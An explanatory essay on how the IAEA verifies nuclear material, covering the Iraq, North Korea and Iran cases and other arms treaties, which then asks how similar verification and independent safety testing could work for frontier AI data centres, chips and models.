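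Most states accept safeguards under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to checks on all their nuclear material. In 2025 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications at more than 1,400 sites, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* (2026). The agency had only about 275 inspectors regularly in the field in 2022, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022), so it can't keep two at every plant as the NRC does. It inspects continuously only where there is a lot of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

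### How much material, and how soon

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (a form of an element with a particular atomic mass) that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually to 3 to 5 per cent for power reactors and about 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons, and a chemical plant can then separate it from the used fuel.

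The IAEA plans its checks around the "significant quantity", which its 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This amount allows for losses during manufacture, so it is more than the minimum a bomb needs. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which some critics think is too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.

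The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. The timeliness goals in the last column, from the IAEA's 2001 glossary, are the target times for detecting a sudden diversion:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make the metal parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
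| Separated uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The agency can allow itself longer in states where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

The goals roughly follow the manufacturing times, except for plutonium metal. A state that took some just after a monthly inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the next one. Harvard's Belfer Center concludes in a paper on the future of safeguards that timely detection will always be very difficult, if not impossible, for separated plutonium and centrifuge enrichment.

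### Accounting for material

The process starts with the state, which describes the design of each nuclear facility and reports the amount, location and form of the nuclear material. Plant operators make most of the underlying measurements. Inspectors check the design against the building and compare the state's reports with the plant's records.

The agency then checks whether the quantities add up. Suppose a plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium powder and measures its whole stock once a year:

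| Item | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 60 kg |
| Receipts | 400 kg |
| Shipments | 390 kg |
| Closing stock according to the books | 60 + 400 − 390 = 70 kg |
| Closing stock as measured | 67 kg |
| Gap | 70 − 67 = 3 kg |

The agency calls this gap "material unaccounted for". It should be zero in a store of sealed fuel rods, because the rods can be counted. But a plant that handles powder will nearly always have a gap, because powder sticks to equipment and every measurement is slightly wrong.

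Whether a 3 kg gap matters depends on the measurement error. For plants of this type, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, which is 2 kg for the 400 kg that passed through. It usually treats a gap as statistically significant if it exceeds two or three standard deviations, which here means 4 or 6 kg. Measurement error could easily explain a gap of 3 kg, but it would hardly ever produce one of 8 kg, which is four standard deviations.

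If someone had taken 8 kg, measurement error could make the gap look smaller or larger. If errors are normally distributed, the gap would exceed 6 kg about 84 per cent of the time and 4 kg about 98 per cent of the time. An alarm threshold of 4 kg would therefore detect more thefts than one of 6 kg, but it would also raise more false alarms. At a plant where nothing had been taken, the gap would exceed 4 kg about once in 44 years and 6 kg about once in 740.

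This method works much less well at a large plant. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel, with the 1 per cent error that the agency expects for such plants. One standard deviation is then 80 kg, so even the lower threshold is 160 kg, or 20 significant quantities. Taking 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 2.3 to 2.9 per cent.

More frequent stocktaking helps, because less material passes through in a month than in a year. But if a scale always reads slightly low, the errors add up from month to month instead of cancelling out. At large plants, the agency therefore has to watch the material as well as count it.

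### Checking the operator's figures

So far the calculation has used the operator's own numbers. If an operator removes 8 kg, leaves the books unchanged and lists the empty containers as full in the closing stocktake, the calculation shows no gap. An operator can also hide a theft by overstating how much material went into waste. To detect false records, inspectors have to measure some of the containers themselves.

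They can't measure everything, so they choose containers at random. The agency's formula for the number to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of containers, D is the number that a cheat would have to tamper with, and β is the chance of missing all of them. Suppose a store has 200 containers, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. Someone who wants 8 kg has to empty four. To have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of those four, inspectors must check 88 containers, which is 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) rounded up. Where the agency needs less assurance, it also uses a 20 per cent chance, which requires checking only 11.

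A more careful cheat might take 200 grams from each of 40 containers. Inspectors would then need to check only 12 containers for a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 40, but they would have to notice that a tenth of its contents was missing. Inspectors therefore use quick tests on many containers and more accurate tests on a few.

Inspectors can quickly test material without opening its container by measuring the gamma rays or neutrons it gives off. For greater accuracy, they take a small sample, and a laboratory dissolves it and measures how much uranium or plutonium it contains. Used fuel is too radioactive to handle, but it glows faintly blue under water, and an inspector with a special viewer can use the glow to tell it from a dummy. Inspectors also check the operator's instruments by having the operator measure material whose composition the agency already knows.

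### Seals, cameras and dust

After measuring a container, inspectors close it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving evidence, so that they can avoid measuring it again. The simplest seals have a unique number and markings. Others run a signal through a fibre-optic loop and record each time somebody opens the loop. Cameras and radiation detectors monitor movements between visits, and some send data to the agency if the state agrees.

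In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). A worker may break a seal by accident, so inspectors have to measure the contents again to find out whether anyone took material. If a state removes the equipment, inspectors who later regain access may still be unable to reconstruct what happened in the meantime, according to a Georgia Tech article on the loss of monitoring in Iran in 2025.

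All these methods apply to material that the agency already knows about, but swipe samples can reveal undeclared work. An inspector wipes a surface with a piece of very clean cotton, and a laboratory examines the dust for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The isotopes in one particle can show how highly the uranium was enriched. If a plant has declared that it enriches only to 5 per cent and a particle contains 60 per cent uranium-235, the state has to explain the discrepancy.

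Particles found at a site may have an innocent explanation, because they travel on people and equipment. Inspectors therefore work in pairs, with one handling the cotton and the other assisting. They first swipe their own hands and clothes to show that they did not bring the particles with them. Inspectors usually collect the samples themselves, but inside the shielded chambers where plants handle highly radioactive material, the operator collects them under the inspectors' direction.

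The agency has two safeguards laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, one for nuclear material and one for environmental samples such as swipes. It also uses a network of laboratories in member states, after checking that they are qualified. In 2023 it collected 600 environmental samples and 565 samples of nuclear material, according to its summary for that year.

### Satellite images and tips from governments

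Inspectors also use commercial satellite images to help decide where to look. The agency bought more than 2,800 of them in 2025, up from fewer than 1,800 in 2022. An image of a new building may give the agency reason to ask about it, but will not show what is happening inside.

Agency analysts also collect news reports, company announcements and scientific papers. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a database that gathers these items automatically twice a day, after which analysts confirm or discard each one by hand.

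Other governments supply some of the most useful leads, including trade data and secret intelligence. The IAEA has no spies and little money to search for hidden sites. The Belfer Center estimates the agency's yearly safeguards budget at slightly more than 3 per cent of the New York City Police Department's.

Russia and some other states object that intelligence may be forged and that the agency may judge states subjectively. The Belfer Center answers that inspectors can test a claim about a particular place by going there. They can sometimes also test documents. In March 2003 the agency reported that documents the United States had supplied about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

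Krawec divides the agency's information into what a state reports about itself, what the agency collects through safeguards, and everything else. In practice, some evidence mixes these sources:

| Evidence | Who produces it | How far it is the agency's own |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and plant records | The state and its operators | Not its own, though inspectors check them |
| Material balance | Operators measure the stock, and the agency checks a sample and repeats the calculation | Partly |
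| Inspectors' measurements | The agency, with the operator's help in moving material | Yes |
| Seals, cameras and detectors | Mostly the agency, which shares some equipment with states or operators | Mostly |
| Swipe samples | Inspectors collect nearly all of them, and agency or member-state laboratories analyse them | Mostly |
| Satellite images | Companies take them, and the agency chooses and interprets them | Partly |
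| Trade data and intelligence | Other governments | Not its own unless inspectors can confirm it |

The agency always judges this evidence itself. Its staff draw the technical conclusions, and its Board of Governors, made up of member states, can find that a state has broken its agreement.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Until 1991 the IAEA concentrated on material that states had declared. It assumed that a secret weapons programme would need something from the state's declared nuclear programme, such as fuel or equipment, so checks on declared sites would expose it.

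Iraq proved this wrong. Inspectors had regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, to check the reactor fuel, and had accounted for all of it. Iraqi scientists were doing secret work in other buildings there, and the government was building uranium enrichment plants elsewhere. According to the Belfer Center, inspectors missed the programme because it had no obvious links to declared activities.

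After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights there than any safeguards agreement allowed. The inspectors soon found that Iraq had been working on several methods of enriching uranium, including one that separated isotopes with large magnets. It later emerged that after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also planned to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel that the IAEA was checking. Inspectors might not have discovered the extraction until their next visit.

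The agency's measurements at Tuwaitha were accurate, but Iraq had supplied the list of what to measure. The IAEA now distinguishes the correctness of a declaration (the material it lists is there) from its completeness (the state has left nothing out). More visits to the same reactors would have improved only the evidence for correctness.

In 1992 the board confirmed that the agency could demand a "special inspection" of other places if a state's information was inadequate.

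### North Korea's plutonium

The first serious test of completeness came in North Korea, whose safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that in a single operation in 1990 it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel at its Yongbyon reactor. Inspectors took swipe samples inside the plant where the plutonium had been separated.

Plutonium contains a small amount of plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.35 years. Chemically separating plutonium from used fuel also removes the americium. New americium then builds up at a known rate, so the ratio of the two isotopes shows when the separation took place.

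If the process removed all the americium, the ratio R after t years is

R = e^(λt) − 1, where λ = ln 2 / 14.35, or about 0.048 per year

A ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 of 0.05 means that someone separated the plutonium about one year earlier, 0.10 means two years, and 0.16 means three. (These figures ignore the decay of americium itself, which is very slow.) The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, they should all have given the same date.

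Another clue came from plutonium-240, whose share grows the longer fuel stays in a reactor. Plutonium and the waste from separating it should contain the same mix of isotopes if they come from the same fuel. The waste inspectors sampled did not match the plutonium North Korea showed them, which suggested there was more plutonium they had not seen.

This was strong evidence because it did not depend on North Korean records. The government seems not to have expected the agency's test, and rewriting the accounts could not have made the old dust match the declaration. But the agency did not yet have its own laboratory for analysing such tiny traces and relied partly on American ones.

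The samples also could not show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. To find out, inspectors wanted to examine two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste in American satellite images. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites. In February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a special inspection, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the board found it in breach of its agreement and referred the case to the Security Council.

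North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993 but left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Belfer Center doesn't count the case as a failure of safeguards, because inspectors found the contradiction almost as soon as they started work. That is a fair judgement of their detective work, but the agency could not force its way into the waste sites, so it never established how much plutonium North Korea had hidden.

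### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to strengthen safeguards. Some changes, such as taking swipe samples in places inspectors could already enter, needed no new treaty. Others needed states' consent, and in 1997 the board approved a model agreement for them, the Additional Protocol.

One is a much broader declaration, in which the state has to report on uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make items such as centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. The protocol would have required Iraq to describe a building at Tuwaitha even if it held no declared material, which the older rules did not, and leaving the building out would itself have been a violation.

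The other is "complementary access" to more places. Inspectors can enter any part of a declared nuclear site and other locations the state has listed. They can also ask to take environmental samples at a place the state has not listed. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way, for example at a neighbouring location.

The agency normally has to give 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for another purpose, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. That leaves little time to dismantle a production line or clean every surface well enough to defeat a swipe test. Under the older rules, most facilities get a week's notice of an ordinary inspection, though the agency may also make some unannounced visits.

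The protocol limits inspectors' searches. They may not check the broader declaration mechanically or systematically, and to visit most places outside nuclear sites they need a specific question to resolve. A state can cover equipment or restrict routes to protect commercial and military secrets, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. The protocol also allows sampling over a wide area to look for unknown plants, but only after the board has approved the method.

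Each state decides whether to adopt the protocol. At the end of 2025, 138 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards had done so, according to El Balad. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 138. For the other 63, it could confirm this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether their declarations were complete. It reached the same limited conclusion for 32 states without the protocol, where it has fewer ways to look for a programme like Iraq's.

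## When an international agency can produce its own evidence

The IAEA's record suggests seven conditions for an international agency to produce its own evidence and get results from it:

- A legal right of entry. Inspectors in Iraq measured the declared fuel correctly but had no routine right to look in other buildings.
- A physical trace that inspectors can measure and a state can't easily hide, such as the plutonium dust in North Korea.
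- An agreed baseline, because nobody can tell that 8 kg is missing without knowing how much there was.
- The agency's own instruments, laboratories and staff, so that its findings don't depend on a government with an interest in the result.
- Secure money, which members can't easily withhold after an unwelcome finding.
- Protection of secrets, without which a state has a good reason to keep inspectors out.
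- Governments willing to act on a finding. North Korea kept inspectors away from its waste sites and never had to open them.

Iran is the best test of this list. Inspectors there once had some of the widest access any state has agreed to, and now have almost none.

### Iran under the 2015 agreement

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China and three European powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and stockpile only about 200 kg of it. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to tell the IAEA about any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one.

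Inspectors also monitored Iran's production of uranium ore and the workshops that made its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. A secret enrichment plant would have needed uranium and centrifuges that inspectors had never seen, so Iran would have had to hide a whole supply chain.

If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, the procedure for settling the dispute could take 24 days. Critics said this gave Iran time to clean up the site. That objection is serious for work on computers or ordinary explosives, which people can clear away in a day, but weaker for uranium, because particles can stay in a building long after the equipment has gone.

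The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and from 2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another. Inspectors measured and reported these breaches. Their evidence was still good because Iran had not yet restricted their access.

### What inspectors lost in 2021

That changed on 23 February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and giving early notice of new facilities. Inspectors also lost access to the centrifuge workshops, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its board. The agency's cameras kept recording for a time, but Iran held on to the recordings, and in 2022 it removed many of the cameras.

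Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants, so their figures for uranium remained excellent. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the bombing began in June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg.

The inspectors' knowledge of how many centrifuges had been made got steadily worse. Suppose the workshops could make anything from zero to 100 centrifuges a month. After a year without access, inspectors would be unsure about as many as 1,200 machines, and by June 2025 about more than 5,000. A single visit could not remove this uncertainty, because an inspector can count the machines in a workshop but not those that left it years before.

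The loss of early notice also mattered, because under the older rule a state normally doesn't have to describe a new facility until 180 days before nuclear material arrives. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started first. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*.

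### The finding and the strikes

The IAEA had meanwhile spent years investigating uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. In May 2025 it sent its board a full assessment. The assessment contained clear evidence that Iran had violated its obligations but no evidence of a current illicit programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. On 12 June the board found Iran in non-compliance.

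Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Inspectors regained some access. In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections. Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding more information about Iran's uranium. Even so, by February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the strikes had not affected, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The thirteenth was a power plant in the early stages of construction that had no nuclear material.

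On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped. Since then, Iran has admitted inspectors only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, whose three units count as 3 of Iran's 22 declared facilities.

| Period | What inspectors could check | What they could not check |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Declared uranium and plants, ore production, centrifuge workshops, and other places under the Additional Protocol | A few disputed sites, where Iran delayed access |
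| February 2021 to June 2025 | Declared uranium and plants | Centrifuge production and most undeclared places |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | Facilities that the strikes had not affected | Bombed facilities and the stock of highly enriched uranium |
| Since 28 February 2026 | Bushehr | Everything else |

### What the agency can no longer conclude

The 440.9 kg stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235. That is 10.6 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg, or enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, but by its latest report, on 13 November 2026, it had not checked the stock for 17 months.

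In that report, director general Rafael Grossi wrote that the agency could not conclude that "there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material", according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency also can't say where the uranium is, whether Iran is still enriching or how many centrifuges it has. This does not mean that the agency has found a diversion, a point the Iranian news site Tabnak rightly stressed when it published a Persian version of the report.

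Satellite images supply only a small part of the missing information. In early 2026 they showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent remains at one site. If exactly 200 kg is there, the other 240.9 kg would be enough for nearly six weapons.

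The baseline from June 2025 is still useful, but the bombing has made it harder to apply. If inspectors returned and found 400 kg, the missing 40.9 kg would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost one significant quantity. The inspectors would have to work out whether the explosions had scattered it or somebody had taken it.

Even a full recount would not show that Iran has no undeclared material. The agency says it can't give credible assurance of that until Iran applies the Additional Protocol again, so it was already unable to draw that conclusion before the war.

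### A legal right without access

Throughout these years, the IAEA kept its basic legal right to inspect declared material. Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974, and the agency holds that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. Inspections on the ground therefore require much more than a right of entry.

Iran replies that attacks and continuing threats have made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. The IAEA agrees that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has offered to discuss how inspectors could work safely, but it does not accept that Iran may delay inspections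 until the threats end.

Iran's safety argument is strongest for bombed tunnels, which may be dangerous to enter. It doesn't explain why inspectors have also been unable to visit the Tehran research reactor, which the June 2025 strikes did not affect. It also doesn't explain why Iran has not sent a written account of its uranium, which would not require inspectors to enter the tunnels.

Iran may have another reason to withhold that account, because an attacker could use a list of the uranium's locations to choose targets. This makes secrecy much harder to protect than in ordinary safeguards, where the worry is that a visitor might learn how a machine works.

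Suspicion grew in November 2026, when the US State Department offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran said the offer could encourage inspectors to spy for Washington, and Grossi promised to try to protect confidential information. The fear has a precedent. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used a separate United Nations inspection body in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. An agency can punish an inspector who leaks, but this does little to reassure a state that expects to be bombed.

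Money and staff seem to matter less in Iran, since the IAEA says its inspectors could return at short notice, but shortages of either could still limit its work elsewhere. A machine-written summary by AllMind, which is a weak source for the exact figure, put the agency's overdue contributions at about €135 million in late 2025 and warned that the shortfall could affect operations and staff pay. Late payments make an agency vulnerable even if no member is trying to influence its findings.

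### Acting on a finding

On 9 September 2026, the board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto action by the Council. When the board last reported Iran, in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The association thinks the Council is unlikely to act this time.

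*IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, calling the referral "an exercise in futility". The referral has not restored inspectors' access so far. At the next board meeting, in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

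Some governments were willing to act against Iran and bombed it. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) describes the 2025 strikes as a major blow to verification as well as to the nuclear programme. Governments' willingness to act helps an agency only if the action makes cooperation more attractive than refusal. Military action has now followed IAEA findings twice, and whether or not the findings influenced the attackers, other states may conclude that admitting inspectors is dangerous.

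On 17 June 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum that could have given inspectors another way to return. It left the fate of the enriched uranium to a final agreement, with one option being to dilute the uranium in Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. In November, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's conditions.

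### Intelligence from interested governments

Some leads in the Iranian investigation came from Iran's enemies. In 2018, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly said that a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran was a secret nuclear store. IAEA inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found particles of processed uranium.

Iran accuses the agency of partiality. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes how this accusation grew louder after the June 2025 finding and the strikes. In September 2026, Iran's mission in Vienna called the agency's reporting "politically influenced".

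The usual reply is that the agency checks governments' tips independently, and Krawec thinks this cross-checking is what makes the system work. The finding at Turquzabad rested on the agency's own samples, so it did not depend on trusting Israel. Iran could still argue that someone had planted the uranium, but it would then have to explain the pattern of particles that inspectors found.

Corroborating tips doesn't make the choice of leads impartial. Suppose two states each hide one site, and other governments send the agency a tip about only one of them. The agency can test that tip perfectly and still expose only the state with more powerful enemies. To reduce this bias, it needs to find its own leads, using sources such as satellite images and the broader declarations that states make under the Additional Protocol. Iran stopped making those declarations in 2021, which left the agency more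 dependent on outside tips there.

### Chemical weapons, nuclear tests and germs

Three other treaties show what happens when the mix of conditions is different.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors a stronger right of entry than IAEA inspectors have. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The treaty organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Yet no state has formally requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. A government that requests one may reveal its intelligence, provoke a request in return and look foolish if inspectors find nothing. A right that only governments can invoke may therefore produce no evidence.

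The organisation has still produced findings by other means. In 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. They based this partly on the sarin's chemical profile, which matched Syria's former stock. They could not visit the site, so they relied on samples that others had collected. In 2021 the organisation's members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty that Russia could not veto.

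An international agency can detect a nuclear test from abroad because the vibrations and radioactive material it produces can cross borders. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a network of more than 300 stations that measure vibrations in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The treaty has not taken effect because several required states have not ratified it, so its organisation can't send inspectors. But its network recorded all six of North Korea's nuclear tests without anyone entering the country.

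The size of the signal limits this method. A common formula for tests in hard rock gives the seismic magnitude as

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where Y is the explosive yield in kilotons. One kiloton produces a magnitude of 4.45. If a state muffles the blast 70-fold by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, the magnitude falls to about 3.1, which the network would not reliably detect in much of the world. Seismic waves also can't prove that an explosion was nuclear. For that, the stations usually need to catch radioactive gas that has leaked out.

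The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that they would miss cheats and expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. Both concerns have some basis. A factory that grows microbes for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons, and a state can destroy all but a vial of its stock and regrow the rest. But without inspectors, no international body routinely collects evidence on whether members comply.

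### Chips, data centres and copies

AI would meet some of the conditions for large data centres and very few for the models themselves.

Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity. A data centre with 100,000 chips that each need 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, draws 140 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Nearly all of that becomes heat. Krawec suggests studying whether thermal and radar images from satellites could help assess such sites. An agency might be able to detect the sites without anyone's permission, as with nuclear tests, but an image would not show whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one.

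Inspectors could also count chips. The IAEA's sampling formula works for any objects that a cheat has to move or replace. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips but has secretly sent 1,000 of them elsewhere. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, inspectors would need to check only about 230 of the places where the declared chips should be (100,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/1,000)) ≈ 230). But companies have already bought huge numbers of chips that no international body has recorded. As with Iran's centrifuges, every month of unrecorded production makes the baseline harder to reconstruct.

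Nuclear accounting also relies on the stock in one place shrinking when material leaves it. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training sets), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send it in about 13 minutes. A complete count of the copies in a data centre would not show whether another copy exists elsewhere.

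A model's capabilities are even harder to verify, because no single measurement shows what it can do in the way that one can show how highly uranium is enriched. Someone has to run the model on suitable tests, as national AI testing bodies do with models that companies give them. If a model fails a test, the tester may only have prompted it badly, and the company can add abilities later through further training. There is also no agreed threshold for AI equivalent to the significant quantity of nuclear material, which is based on the physics of a bomb.

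Models are easy to copy, which makes copies hard to track and would also make secrets hard to protect. Unlike an inspector in a centrifuge hall, an inspector with full access to a model could leave with a working copy. An agency would probably have to run its tests on the company's computers and take away only the results, which would make it harder to verify that the company had supplied the right model.

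### An "IAEA for AI"

Krawec mapped 24 of the IAEA's tools to AI and asked how hard each would be to adopt technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could work. She discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Overall feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | A searchable record of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High |
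| Voluntary reporting by states | Companies publish incidents, known misuse and the results of safety tests | Medium |
| Inventory of nuclear material | Companies send a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

The ratings depend mainly on whether consent is needed. Researchers could build the database without asking anyone, but voluntary reports require companies to agree, and the inventory requires an authority that can demand it.

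None of the three would give an agency much evidence of its own. The database would gather what others had published, and the other two would consist of companies' statements. Even the hardware list, the hardest to obtain, would be only a declaration until an inspector checked it. Krawec recommends combining public information and voluntary disclosures with measurements, inspections or monitoring of computing by third parties. The measurements, inspections and monitoring would supply most of the independent evidence, but they also need the most cooperation.

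She takes no position on whether the world should create an "IAEA for AI", which OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023 for the most powerful systems. She notes that critics tend to reject the idea because the technology, the means of enforcement and the role of states all differ from the nuclear case.

One difference between the IAEA and an AI agency seems especially important: who would face inspection. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which of their civilian facilities the IAEA may inspect. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, the two countries most able to refuse, because their companies develop most of the leading AI models.

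States without nuclear weapons accepted full safeguards in return for benefits that included help with civilian nuclear technology. Krawec suggests looking for an equivalent incentive in AI. Access to advanced chips might work, but it would do little to persuade a country that already makes or controls them.

A further objection is that an AI agency would be far too late if it took as long as the IAEA to gain comparable powers. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, 40 years before its board approved the Additional Protocol. Krawec's answer is to adopt individual tools now, without waiting for a treaty. This is sensible for tracking data centres, which outsiders can already partly observe, but it would not give inspectors access to a model that a company or government wanted to keep private.

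## Frontier AI: who produces the safety evidence now

AI companies design and run most of the safety tests on their own models and judge the results. Government bodies and private evaluators also test models, but nearly always with the developer's permission. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which has had the legal power to test a model itself since August 2026. By early December it had apparently only asked companies for information.

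Researchers call these tests evaluations. Some measure what a model can do, such as break into computer systems, and others measure how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives users. The most prominent private evaluator is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. The table shows who carries out each step as of December 2026.

| Body | Devises the test | Collects the results | Judges the results | Basis of its access |
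|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their own staff | Their own staff, who also hold the records | Their own managers, who decide whether to release the model | They own the model |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own staff | Its own staff | Its own staff, who can't block a release | Companies' consent |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Its own staff | Its own staff | Its own staff, who can't block a release | Companies' consent |
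| Private evaluators such as METR | The evaluator, within a scope agreed with the company | The evaluator, often from the company's data | The evaluator, though the company can usually redact the report | Private contracts |
| EU AI Office | The office or experts it appoints, though it has apparently not done so yet | So far, the companies, by answering questions | The office, which can order changes and impose fines | Law |

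### Testing by consent

The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that writes its own tests and runs them on models that companies share with it, sometimes before release. Its work comes close to regulator-led evidence, but it is not a regulator and can't require companies to share their models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, also tests models under voluntary agreements.

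Most other governments can do even less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions where no frontier developer has its headquarters. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on what they found. A bad test result therefore rarely has legal consequences, though a count of provisions doesn't measure how well each one works.

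Private evaluators depend on contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used non-public information. They described four levels of assurance and placed the best existing practice at the lowest. They thought the top two levels were not yet feasible, including the highest, at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

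Several people who wrote the paper work for METR and other evaluators, which would benefit if companies had to undergo more audits. Their account of current practice is still credible because they admit how little assurance their own work could give.

### The EU's power to test models

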